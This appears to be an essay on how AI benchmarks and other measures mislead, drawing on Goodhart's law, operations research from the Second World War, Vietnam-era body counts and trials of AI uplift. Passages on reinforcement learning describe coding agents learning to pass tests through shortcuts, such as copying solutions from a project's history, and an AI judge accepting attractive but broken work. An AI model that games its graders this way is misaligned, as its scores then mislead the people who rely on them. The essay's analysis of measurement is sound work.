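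Better models are not the only reason the index rose to 15.8%. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the newer runs gave agents professional software, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, compared with $30 in the first tests. The score corresponds to 38 of 240 projects. If we treat these projects as a random sample of freelance work, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 21%.

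The evaluators' reliability is hard to judge. Scale Labs reports that they agree 94.4% of the time, but almost all projects failed in the early tests, and two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. We also don't know how often a second freelancer's work would be judged at least as good as the first's. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of human patches, so the equivalent rate here may be well below 100%. Epoch AI's benchmark review *Remote Labor Index* rates the index "Not enough info".

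The results also add to the doubts that SWE-Lancer raised about time horizons. On this index, models succeed slightly more often at projects that took freelancers longer. Digital art may take a person hours and a model minutes, and models still can't transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

Neither benchmark covers a whole job. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking, and projects that require contact with other people. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on such benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness. But they think the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over entire digital professions.

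Epoch AI has tested models more directly, on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and could not yet automate Epoch's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, finds that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees, although two of them lead its capabilities index. This is one employer's judgment on a small number of tasks, but the employer knows what it needs from the work.

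### When a score becomes a target

Grader errors can get worse when people start using a score to make decisions. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone relies on them for control. British officials had found a stable relation between interest rates and how much money people wanted to hold, but the relation broke down when they tried to use it to steer the money supply. The popular version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is a later rewording.

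Donald Campbell, the psychologist who had worked with Fiske on validation, stated a related law in the 1970s. The more people use a number for social decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples was a school programme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught pupils the answers to questions from the test. The scores then no longer measured learning, and the pupils lost time they could have spent learning something more useful. Armed forces have had similar trouble with counts of their own success.

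David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four ways such measures fail: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional variant requires no cheating. Suppose a system's score is *S* = *Q* + *N*, where *Q* is its true quality and *N* is everything else that affects the score, such as luck or a style that happens to suit the grader. *Q* and *N* are independent and vary equally. If we select a system because it scored 20 points above average, we have no reason to attribute more of the lead to one part than to the other, so we should expect it to be 10 points better in quality. More generally, if both parts follow a normal distribution,

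expected lead in quality = lead in score × Var(*Q*)/(Var(*Q*) + Var(*N*))

The error grows with the number of systems we choose from. Let *Q* and *N* each have a standard deviation of 10 points. A developer who tries ten versions of a system and keeps the one with the highest score should expect that score to be about 22 points above average and the quality to be about 11 points above average. With 100 versions, these figures rise to about 35 and 18 points. The developer gets a better system by choosing from 100 versions, but the score overstates its quality by about 18 points instead of 11.

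In the extremal variant, a relation holds in the usual range and fails outside it. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace the Remote Labor Index's human evaluators with an AI judge. It tuned the judge on projects from four earlier models, and humans had accepted 3.3% of those projects. The judge then accepted far too many projects from newer models, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's (humans accepted 6.3%) and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's (humans accepted 8.3%). In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model was malformed. A judge can detect this only by opening and inspecting the 3D file. The judge's ranking of the models was still close to the human ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

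The causal variant arises when two things usually occur together but improving one doesn't improve the other. Careful programmers tend to write code that passes tests and is easy to read. If a developer trains an agent only to pass tests, its code won't necessarily become more readable, because the programmers' care produced both qualities.

In the adversarial variant, someone with a different goal exploits the measure, as the contractors in Texarkana did. An agent that copies a solution from a project's history has much the same effect on a benchmark, whether or not it makes sense to say the agent has a goal.

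Training optimizes for a measure much more strongly than choosing among 100 finished versions does. Developers often train coding agents by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, and the reward often depends on automated tests like those in SWE-bench. If a shortcut passes the tests, the agent becomes more likely to use it. An agent can therefore learn to exploit a type of grader by training on similar tasks, without seeing the benchmark's own questions. But it also learns many useful things this way, since real software has to pass tests too.

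Companies have commercial reasons to apply this pressure. The opening lines of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its flagship model, mention scores of 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench. For *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared for only one model. Baack and colleagues argue that developers use the scores more to tell a story of progress than to help people compare models.

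Some of this variety is reasonable, since an image generator and a coding model need different tests. But companies that choose which benchmarks to report can mislead readers even if every score is accurate. If two companies' models are equally good and take the same 20 benchmarks, chance alone will put each ahead on about ten, and each company can truthfully announce only the benchmarks where its model leads.

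There is only weak evidence so far that the gap between scores and real work is growing. In METR's study, the automated scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the adjusted acceptance rates, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The Remote Labor Index is evidence that at least some of the progress is real, because its human evaluators apply a demanding standard and most of its projects are private.

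### What better grading costs

Evaluators can reduce grader error by checking tasks more carefully, keeping them private and having people judge the results, all of which OpenAI recommends. Checking tasks takes a lot of work and doesn't always succeed. To create SWE-bench Verified, three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and at least 82 flawed tasks still got through. AI is making such checks easier. In the audit of SWE-bench Pro, agents found most of the tasks that humans considered broken, though they missed many with incomplete tests.

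Running a test on realistic work can cost more than collecting the work, and the cost recurs with every new model. Mazeika and colleagues paid freelancers an average of $41 for each past project. At current budgets, a full run of 240 projects costs up to $12,000, or $36,000 for Fable 5, and three evaluators then have to judge each result. Scale Labs acknowledges that this makes it hard to test new agents often.

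A cheaper method is to let a program or an AI model grade everything and have people check a sample of its verdicts. The sample provides estimates of *a* and *b*, the two error rates, and the evaluator can then solve the earlier formula for the true success rate:

*p* = (score − *b*)/(1 − *a* − *b*)

If a judge wrongly fails 20% of successes and wrongly passes 20% of failures, an observed score of 68% means a true rate of 80%. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests. But it works only while the error rates stay the same, and the Center for AI Safety's judge became much less accurate within one generation of models. People would have to check a new sample for every important model, which is still much less work than judging everything themselves.

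Private tasks make it harder for models to memorise answers, but developers can still train on similar tasks. Keeping tasks private also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the benchmark. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Pro because 731 of its tasks are public, whereas only ten of the Remote Labor Index's projects are. A benchmark's owners can show the private tasks to independent auditors, but must then trust more people to keep the tasks secret.

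Human judgement can become a target too. Remote Labor Index evaluators have a fixed amount of time for each project, and an attractive picture may persuade someone who doesn't open the 3D model behind it. If developers trained agents on such verdicts, they would reward work that looks finished in the time an evaluator has to inspect it.

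## What military analysts learned from counting the wrong outcomes

Armed forces had to judge their work from incomplete counts long before anyone tested AI agents, and their analysts distinguish measures of performance from measures of effectiveness. A measure of performance shows how well a force carries out an activity, such as how many aircraft a ship's guns shoot down. A measure of effectiveness shows whether the activity serves its purpose, such as whether the ship arrives. Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Performance Measurement in Military Operations*, express the difference mathematically. A pure measure of performance depends only on what the force does, whereas a measure of effectiveness is meant to approximate success, which also depends on the enemy and the circumstances.

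When Germany began bombing British cities in 1940, anti-aircraft gunners fired about 20,000 shells for every bomber they brought down. By the following summer, better methods and instruments had cut this to about 4,000, according to the Naval Submarine League's *World War II Operations Research*. This fivefold improvement in gunnery doesn't measure how many bombs fell on London. *Critique of Air Defense Measures of Effectiveness* therefore judges such figures by how well they reflect whether a defence accomplishes its mission.

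### Guns that rarely hit their target

The classic example comes from *Methods of Operations Research* (Morse and Kimball, 1951). Morse directed the US Navy's wartime operations research group, whose scientists used data from operations to advise commanders. At the start of the Second World War, air attacks seriously damaged many British merchant ships in the Mediterranean. Britain put anti-aircraft guns and crews on some of the ships, but the programme was expensive, the guns were needed elsewhere, and the gun crews had little training. The gunners shot down the attacker in only about 4% of attacks. People argued for nearly a year over whether to continue the programme. The main point in its favour was that the guns made the ships' crews feel safer.

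Analysts then realised that they should be counting ships. They compared attacks in which a ship fired its guns with attacks in which it didn't. Naval Gazing, a naval history blog, reports that level bombers sank 25% of the ships that did not fire and 10% of those that did. Morse and Kimball put the improvement at more than a factor of two and report similar results for dive-bombing. They considered the guns well worth their cost, and the ships kept them.

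Shooting down planes can explain only a small part of this difference. If the gunners destroyed 4% of the attackers before any of them could drop a bomb, and had no other effect, the share of ships sunk would fall from 25% to 24%. If the guns caused the whole improvement, the other 14 percentage points must come from their effect on the pilots who survived. A pilot under fire may keep his distance or release his bombs too early. The analysts found that bombing was considerably less accurate when the guns were firing. A count of destroyed aircraft omits this indirect effect, which depends on how pilots react.

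But the comparison may not have been fair. The ships that did not fire included some without guns and some that had guns but didn't use them. A crew might fail to fire because it never saw the plane coming, and a pilot who surprises a ship can probably aim better. Suppose half of the ships that did not fire were taken by surprise, and bombers sink 40% of surprised ships and 10% of all others, whether or not the ship fires. The group that did not fire would lose 25% of its ships, and the group that fired would lose 10%. These are the rates the analysts observed, even though the guns have no effect in this example.

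To decide whether to install guns, it is better to compare all ships with guns to all ships without them, because an armed ship taken by surprise still counts as armed. Even this comparison could make the guns look less effective than they were if the navy armed the ships on the most dangerous routes first. Only assigning the guns at random would have reliably avoided such problems.

Loss rates per attack also leave out attacks that never happened. The U.S. Navy (1945) believed that anti-aircraft fire had driven away a large percentage of potential attackers. If those pilots went home, the guns did more good than the comparison suggests, but if they looked for an unarmed ship instead, part of the benefit came at that ship's expense. The guns probably helped, since less accurate bombing is what one would expect if they spoiled the pilots' aim, but the size of the benefit is much less certain.

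The same measure can also become better or worse when the enemy changes tactics. By April 1945, Japanese pilots were deliberately crashing into American ships. The U.S. Navy pointed out that gunfire could not scare off pilots who intended to die, and that an attacking plane would almost certainly hit its target unless gunners shot it down or badly damaged it. The share of planes shot down was therefore close to a measure of effectiveness against these attacks.

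### Ships saved as a common unit

An analyst can also count the right events but divide by the wrong number. In 1941 and 1942, packs of German U-boats in the North Atlantic sank about the same number of merchant ships per attack, regardless of the convoy's size. Larger convoys therefore lost a smaller share of their ships in each attack, a benefit that losses per attack don't show. If an attack sinks three ships, a convoy of 30 loses 10% and a convoy of 60 loses 5%. Naval Gazing adds that large convoys were only very slightly easier to find, so sailing in bigger groups lowered the risk to each ship.

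Bigger convoys also had more escorts. Morse and Kimball found that the number of merchant ships lost per attack was roughly proportional to the number of U-boats and inversely proportional to the number of escorts, while the number of U-boats sunk was proportional to both:

ships lost ∝ *n*/*c*

U-boats sunk ∝ *nc*

U-boats sunk per ship lost ∝ *c*²

Here *n* is the number of U-boats and *c* is the number of escorts. Doubling the escorts would therefore quadruple the number of U-boats that Germany lost for each ship it sank. The formula held only for moderate numbers of each. After the Allies enlarged their convoys, attacking them became so dangerous that the U-boats went elsewhere, and the Allies gained more than the formula predicted.

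In another case, patrol planes did nearly all their flying close to shore and found most submarines there, which seemed to planners a good reason to keep flying there. Analysts then divided sightings by hours flown and found that the planes further out were far more productive. After the planners moved some flights offshore, the submarines there became more cautious, but the offshore flights still found about three times as many per hour as the inshore ones. Morse and Kimball note that patrol planes had other uses, some of which favoured flying near the coast.

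Their most ambitious comparison covered four ways of using aircraft against U-boats in late 1942. A sortie is one flight by one aircraft.

| Use of aircraft | Estimated ships saved per 100 sorties |
|---|---|
| Escorting convoys under threat of attack | about 30 |
| Patrolling the Bay of Biscay | 4 to 5 |
| Escorting all convoys at all times | about 3 |
| Bombing U-boat bases | about 1 |

Analysts reached the last estimate by tracing an indirect effect. Bombing the bases sank no U-boats in port, so counting sinkings would have shown no benefit. However, photographs of the damage suggested that about 1,100 sorties had delayed repairs enough to prevent 15 months of U-boat patrols. A U-boat on patrol sank about 0.8 ships a month, so the raids saved about 12 ships, or roughly one per 100 sorties.

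The analysts added together two effects of sorties in the Bay of Biscay, which U-boats had to cross to reach the Atlantic. On average, a hundred sorties sank about half a U-boat, which saved three or four ships, and delayed other U-boats enough to save about one more ship.

Each estimate is only as reliable as its least certain step. If convoys became safer and U-boats sank fewer ships a month, the benefit of keeping a U-boat in port would shrink too. Morse and Kimball advise treating two very different tactics as equally good unless their estimates differ by a factor of about three. By this rule, the estimates don't settle whether patrolling the Bay was better than escorting every convoy, but they clearly favour escorting threatened convoys. AI evaluators could use the same approach to compare very different uses of a system if they agree on the final outcome and can estimate each step towards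 it.

### Counting the dead in Vietnam

Britain's survival depended on ships arriving, so it was easy to agree on which outcome to count. In the Vietnam War, the United States wanted a stable, non-communist government in South Vietnam, but had no obvious way to count progress towards one. American forces were fighting an insurgency, and there was no front line that analysts could follow on a map.

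Before becoming US Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara ran Ford, where quantitative methods had helped rescue a failing business. He brought these methods to the Pentagon. *Are We Winning?* (Mushen and Schroden, 2014), a history of how the US military assesses its operations, explains that in 1966 the United States adopted a strategy of attrition, which meant killing enemy fighters faster than the enemy could replace them. The point when losses overtook replacements was called the crossover point. Counting enemy dead followed naturally from this strategy, and the "body count" was the main measure of progress from 1966 to 1968.

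Finding the crossover point requires accurate numbers. Suppose the enemy recruits 10,000 fighters a month and loses 8,000. If American units overstate the deaths by 30%, they report 10,400, and headquarters believes the enemy is shrinking by 400 fighters a month when it is growing by 2,000. The counts reported during the war were wrong because units often couldn't confirm how many people they had killed, some raised their numbers to please their superiors, and some included civilians.

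The counts also changed how soldiers behaved. Blanken and Lepore cite historians who describe command posts with "box scores" on large chalkboards, and units that earned medals, promotions and time off from field duty for high counts. General William Westmoreland, who commanded the American forces, issued a special commendation to an infantry brigade that claimed 128 enemy dead at My Lai, where American soldiers had actually massacred civilians.

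Even an accurate body count would have left out most of what the United States wanted to know, such as whether villagers trusted the government, or whether an attack that killed ten fighters had driven twenty others to join them. Heavy firepower helped raise the count, but it also killed civilians whose support the government needed. McNamara later acknowledged that Westmoreland's strategy had undermined the programme to win over the population.

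According to official statistics, the war reached the crossover point in December 1966. In November 1967, Westmoreland visited Washington and spoke of a "light at the end of the tunnel", and President Johnson's popularity rose by ten points in a month. In late January 1968, communist forces attacked towns and cities across South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive.

### Thirteen thousand hamlets and one number

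American officials did try to measure political control directly. Every month, the Hamlet Evaluation System collected survey data on 11,000 to 13,000 hamlets, the small settlements that made up South Vietnam's villages. It scored each hamlet on six major factors and combined the results into an overall "pacification" figure for the Pentagon. Control over a rural population depends on whether people in thousands of places pay taxes to the government, pass information to the insurgents or dare to stand for local office. In principle, the survey was a much better measure of this than the body count, because repeated data from many hamlets could reveal changes that no single battle or village would show.

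Mushen and Schroden criticise the system for turning complicated local conditions into scores that could be highly arbitrary. The scores left out the qualitative details that explained them, and the distant headquarters that analysed the data lost even more of the local context. Averaging can also hide local changes. If the government gains control of 1,000 hamlets near the capital and loses 1,000 along an important supply route, the national figure may not change. A hamlet could also receive a moderate score because it is moderately safe or because it has both a new school and a hidden insurgent network, and these situations call for different responses.

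Wide coverage helps detect a diffuse effect only if the individual measurements mean roughly the same thing everywhere. If officials everywhere tend to mistake fear for loyalty, surveying more hamlets won't correct the error.

### The wrong measure or the wrong strategy

In the early 1970s, the American pollster Daniel Yankelovich described a way of thinking that has become known as the McNamara fallacy. It has four steps:

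1. Measure whatever is easy to measure. This is fine as far as it goes.
2. Disregard what is hard to measure, or give it an arbitrary number, which is misleading.
3. Presume that what is hard to measure isn't important.
4. Say that it doesn't exist.

The description fits the war better than it fits McNamara's own account of his views. In his memoir, which Blanken and Lepore quote, he accepts that some things can't be quantified but insists on counting what can be, including deaths in a war of attrition. That view matches the first step of the description, not the fourth. The Hamlet Evaluation System is closer to the second half of step two, because it assigned numbers to something hard to measure instead of ignoring it.

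A rival explanation is that the strategy was wrong and the measures followed from it. Mushen and Schroden consider this the body count's most fundamental problem, more serious than its inaccuracy. If killing fighters faster than the enemy could replace them had been enough to secure South Vietnam, an accurate body count would have been a reasonable measure of progress. Thomas Thayer, who led the Pentagon's analysis of the war and combined body counts, hamlet scores and qualitative reports in a regular review, also blamed the strategy of attrition for making the number of communist fighters so important. He acknowledged the flaws in the data but still believed that systematic analysis could work in a counterinsurgency.

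The two explanations suggest different remedies, since a better measure than the body count would have done little good if commanders had kept the same strategy. But the inflated counts also helped keep that strategy in place by making its flaws harder to notice. An accurate count might have shown that the enemy was replacing its losses, and so that attrition was failing to wear it down. Commanders would have needed other evidence to discover that even successful attrition might not produce a stable government. On the whole, the strategy seems to have been the deeper problem.

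### Why a poor measure makes its users optimistic

Blanken and Lepore use economic theory to explain how a measure can mislead a government and misdirect its army. Their model has a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it. In the wars this section covers, the principal is the political and military leadership in Washington, and the agent is the armed forces in the field.

The principal's success *v*(*a*, *ω*) depends on the agent's actions *a* and the state of the war *ω*, for instance how strong the enemy is. The principal can't observe any of these directly, so it has to choose a metric *p*(*a*, *ω*), such as a body count. The agent knows the state of the war and divides a fixed amount of resources among actions. It always uses all its resources, because Blanken and Lepore assume professional soldiers don't shirk.

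An agent either pursues the principal's goal whatever the metric is, or pursues the metric. The principal doesn't know which type of agent it has, but assigns probability *q* to the first.

A metric's informational value *x* is how much the principal learns from it about the war, and its incentive value *y* is how well an agent serves the real goal by pursuing the metric. The two values can differ widely. For example, suppose the army should attack a weak enemy directly and a strong enemy indirectly, and success is worth 20 against the weak enemy and 2 against the strong one.

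- One metric gives the agent 1 point for choosing the right kind of attack and 0 for the wrong kind. An agent that pursues points always does the right thing, but it also always gets 1 point. The principal can't tell whether the war is going very well or only moderately well.
- Another metric gives 1 point for an indirect attack on a weak enemy and 0 for a direct one. Against a strong enemy, it gives 2 points for a direct attack and 1 for an indirect one. The agent now makes the wrong choice every time. But a principal who understands this knows exactly how strong the enemy is, because a weak enemy produces a score of 1 and a strong one a score of 2.

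The principal chooses *x* and *y* to maximise

*U* = *q*[*V*₀ − *K*₀(*x*)] + (1 − *q*)[*V*₁(*y*) − *K*₁(*x*, *y*)] − *C*(*x* + *y*)

*V*₀ is the expected immediate success of an agent that pursues the goal, and *V*₁ is that of an agent that pursues the metric. *K*₀ and *K*₁ are the expected costs of continued conflict, which fall as the metric improves, and *C* is the cost of implementing the metric. Incentives matter only for the second type of agent, so they get less weight as *q* rises. A principal who is sure that the army shares its goal should spend everything on information. If the army is pursuing the metric instead, any trust in it leads the principal to invest too much in information and too little in incentives.

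Misplaced trust also makes the principal too optimistic. Suppose the principal sees a high body count. If the army killed these fighters while pursuing the real goal and protecting villages, the enemy must be in serious trouble, and we can put success at 80 out of 100. If the army put everything into killing, the same count indicates much less success, say 20. A principal who considers both cases equally likely expects 50, even when the army has put everything into killing and the true figure is 20. A metric with worse incentives widens the gap between expected and actual success.

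This holds even if no one lies, since Blanken and Lepore treat the information as verifiable. The inflated counts in Vietnam would therefore have made the optimism worse. But the model assumes that the principal doesn't change its opinion of the agent after seeing the metric. A real government might become suspicious if its army reported enormous counts for years without winning. A badly chosen metric leaves the principal worse off overall in the model, but the model doesn't calculate how long a war lasts, so the claim that bad metrics prolong wars needs further evidence.

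Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom had reached a related result in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). When people divide their effort between a task their employer can measure and one it can't, a stronger reward for the measured task draws effort away from the other. Payment by test scores had a similar effect in Texarkana. An employer can therefore do better by paying a fixed salary than by rewarding the measured work.

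In Blanken and Lepore's model, weakening the reward for a metric would not help. The army uses all its resources anyway, so even a tiny reward makes a metric-driven army follow the metric. The principal has to find a metric that responds to the army's choices in the same way as the real goal does. Actual soldiers probably care about both the metric and the goal, and would care less about body counts if these had less influence on promotions.

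### Two wars compared

Blanken and Lepore argue that the United States had an easier measurement problem in the Second World War than in Vietnam. Most soldiers in the earlier war were draftees who had to serve until it ended, so they could go home only by winning. The armed forces also understood how their work contributed to victory, which largely meant destroying enemy forces and taking territory. In Vietnam, soldiers served one-year tours. Draftees could go home by surviving the year, whatever happened in the war, while career officers had only a year to earn the medals and promotions that depended on the metrics. The army also lacked a clear idea of how military force would produce a stable government.

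The contrast is plausible, but two wars that differ in so many ways can't test the model. The contrast also makes measurement in the Second World War look easier than it was. Everyone involved with the merchant ships wanted them to survive, which removed one reason to distort the numbers. But they still had to work out which numbers to collect, and they argued over the guns for nearly a year while using the wrong measure.

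### Local reports and comparable figures

In RAND's *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012), Ben Connable argued that officers in a counterinsurgency should assess progress from the bottom up, with written reports that explain what the data mean in each place. Higher headquarters would add their own analysis and pass the local reports on, so that leaders could still see the context behind the conclusions. A fall in attacks, for instance, may mean that government forces have made an area safe, or that insurgents control it so firmly that they no longer need to fight. A local officer may know which explanation is right, but an analyst in the capital who sees only the number of attacks can't tell.

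Connable observed that in Vietnam, feeding the assessment process "became a military objective unto itself". Mushen and Schroden report similar problems in Iraq and Afghanistan, where assessors struggled to quantify complex local conditions.

One objection is that commanders need comparable figures. Someone who has to send one spare battalion to one of 40 districts can't easily choose between 40 essays, especially if the writers use words like "stable" differently. In the case of the patrol planes, for example, the crews near the shore could have written excellent reports about the submarines they found, but the planners discovered their mistake only by comparing sightings per hour across zones.

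Written reports can also be biased. Mushen and Schroden found that some recent commanders selected metrics and shaped assessments to support the message they wanted to send to politicians and the public. A commander could slant a written report at least as easily as a metric.

A sensible compromise would be to use a few common measures to find places that differ, and local reports to find out why. Headquarters could also check both by sending independent teams to a random sample of places. AI evaluators already do something similar when they combine benchmark scores with a close reading of selected transcripts. Neither method is much use unless someone has thought about how the measured activity leads to the intended outcome. Blanken and Lepore quote a historian of Vietnam who wrote that the American command went about "measuring everything and, in a real sense, measured nothing".

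### A dogfight as a test of air power

The AlphaDogfight Trials are probably the best-known contest between an AI system and a military professional. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held the final event in August 2020. Eight teams had developed AI pilots for simulated F-16 fighters. The winner, from the small company Heron Systems, then fought an experienced Air Force pilot in a simulator and won 5–0.

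The match was a pure example of a peer-like task. Two opponents flew the same kind of aircraft in a close-range gun duel, and whoever shot down the other won. The result was clear under these conditions, but they favoured the AI. The simulator gave it its opponent's exact position, which a pilot in a real fight has to work out from sensors and sight. The AI also made frequent head-on gun attacks, which training rules forbid human pilots to make because of the risk of collision.

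Kills have some value as a measure of fighter aircraft. In 1943 and 1944, American fighters in the Pacific destroyed about ten Japanese fighters for each one they lost, and Morse and Kimball thought this contributed greatly to the US Navy's success. But that ratio came from real engagements, so it included the effects of training, experience, aircraft design and the decision to fight. AlphaDogfight held most of these fixed and tested manoeuvring and shooting.

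Air forces also do much that never appears in a count of kills. Fighters escort bombers and transport planes, and an escort succeeds if the enemy stays away. Aircraft photograph the enemy, carry supplies and force ground troops to hide or travel at night. About a fifth to a quarter of the estimated benefit of the patrols in the Bay of Biscay came from delaying submarines rather than sinking them. Sometimes the best decision is to avoid a fight, because the pilot is short of fuel, has more important work to do or can't be sure that the other aircraft is hostile. Training an AI pilot only to win duels would not reward it for learning any of this.

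The contest was part of a DARPA programme called Air Combat Evolution, which used the dogfight as a first problem for developing pilots' trust in AI. DARPA did not present the contest as a test of air power. The programme moved to real aircraft in December 2022, when AI systems flew the X-62A, a modified F-16. In September 2023, the AI-controlled X-62A, with safety pilots on board, flew against an F-16 flown by a human. DARPA did not publish who won. Flying a real aircraft safely was a harder test than the simulator, but the engagement was still between only two aircraft.

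In 2025, Saab and Helsing tested an AI system in a Gripen fighter on longer-range combat, where pilots rely on radar and missiles and may never see their opponent. This resembles modern air combat more closely, but a test of one aircraft can't show how a fleet of them would affect a campaign. The enemy might stop contesting the airspace, as the U-boats did when they left the North Atlantic, or it might attack airfields instead. Kill ratios would leave out both the benefit of an enemy withdrawal and the damage to the airfields.

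### Proposals for evaluating military AI

RAND researchers have suggested applying the older military distinction to AI. In *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control* (2021), Walsh, Menthe and colleagues compared the work of Air Force command centres with the games AI developers often use for demonstrations. They found the two very different, and concluded that good results in games don't establish that a system will suit a commander's problem. They proposed evaluating AI with measures of performance, effectiveness and suitability, where suitability means how well a system works in the conditions and organisation where the military wants to use it.

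For an AI system that plans supply flights, the time it takes to produce a plan is a measure of performance. Whether units receive fuel before they run out is a measure of effectiveness, and whether officers can correct the plan when a runway closes is part of suitability. Fast planning may contribute very little if crews need a day to load the aircraft anyway, but an evaluator who looks only at fuel deliveries may blame a good planner for bad weather. Collecting all three measures is therefore useful, as long as nobody treats planning time as proof that supplies arrive.

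The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has studied how language models might influence decisions about war and diplomacy. Its *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models hundreds of scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. The models differed in how readily they recommended escalating a crisis. An average accuracy score would hide this tendency, because many of these decisions have no agreed right answer.

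The tendency matters most if many officials rely on the same model. A slight preference for escalation might go unnoticed in any one memo but still affect how a government behaves over hundreds of decisions. But the benchmark records only recommendations, whose effects depend on whether officials follow them and how other governments respond. A model that rarely recommends force isn't necessarily safer, since an opponent may take more risks if it expects no resistance.

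Wargames, in which people play the governments involved, could add some of these reactions. Evaluators could give some teams an AI adviser and compare their decisions with those of teams without one. But the players know that nobody will die, and the organisers have to assume in advance how the players' choices would affect events. If those assumptions are wrong, a wargame can reward the wrong strategy as consistently as the body count did.

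## What people achieve with AI compared with what they would have achieved without it

Uplift is the difference between what people achieve with an AI system and what the same people would have achieved without it. One way to measure it is to run a wargame in which only some teams have an AI adviser. Uplift depends on the user and the alternatives as well as on the system. A model that answers a medical question perfectly gives no uplift to a doctor who already knew the answer, while a much weaker model may help a patient who had nobody else to ask.

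### How a randomised trial estimates uplift

Let *Y*₀ be the time a programmer needs for a task without AI, and *Y*₁ the time they need for the same task with AI. The time saved is *Y*₀ − *Y*₁. Nobody can observe both numbers, because a programmer who has done the task once already knows the solution. Comparing tasks programmers choose to do with AI to tasks they choose to do by hand can mislead, because they may use AI mainly for easy tasks.

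In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which tasks programmers may do with AI. Hard tasks are then equally likely to be in either group, and with enough tasks, the difference between the groups' average times is a good estimate of the average time saved. The time saved on individual tasks can differ greatly from this average. The estimate also applies only to the people and tasks that enter the trial, which later became a serious problem for METR.

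*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial of this kind. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in mature software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

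The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. The trial was small, the tools it tested are now out of date, and the developers already knew their code very well. But the gap between their estimates and their measured times is a good reason to be careful with self-reported gains.

### When people refuse to work without AI

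METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and a more varied group. METR (2026) has data on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

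Both of the later intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no effect. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks they probably understate how much AI speeds up these developers.

The main reason is that people who expect a lot from AI increasingly refuse to work without it. Some declined to join the trial because they would have had to do half their tasks by hand. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

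Suppose all of a developer's tasks would take equally long without AI, and AI saves 10% of the time on half of them and 60% on the other half. The average saving is 35%. If the developer submits only tasks from the first half, the trial will measure a saving of 10%, however carefully the researchers randomise them.

Other problems affected the tasks that did enter the trial. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Some people ran an agent on one task while working on another, and then found it hard to say how long each had taken. Some also reported that the quality of their finished work depended on whether they had used AI, so comparing times leaves out part of the effect.

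In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) tried to gauge how much the missing tasks might matter. TFD estimated a speedup of 6% across the whole second trial, and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour. The estimate rose to 20% when TFD assumed that half of the relevant tasks and developers were missing, and that AI helped them about as much as it helped the tasks and developers that benefited most in the trial. TFD doesn't present 20% as a best guess, and the data can't show whether the missing tasks resemble the most successful ones in the trial.

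METR is working on a new design, but each option has a drawback. More people might follow the rules in shorter experiments with higher pay, but those experiments would reveal less about ordinary work. Giving developers fixed tasks would stop them from withholding any, but the tasks would no longer come from their own projects. METR could also assign each person to work either always or never with AI, which would reduce the withholding of tasks but make it even harder to recruit people who dislike working without AI.

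### High test scores and little measured uplift in a laboratory

Uplift may be much smaller than benchmark scores suggest, even where a trial can keep a proper comparison group. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading models outperform experts on several written biology tests, which has raised concerns that models could help beginners acquire laboratory skills they might misuse. Its trial tested how much models help in practice, with 153 novices, most of them undergraduates.

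Participants worked on laboratory tasks for eight weeks without human guidance. One group could use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other could use the internet but no AI. The main outcome was whether someone completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of 76 without it (6.6%).

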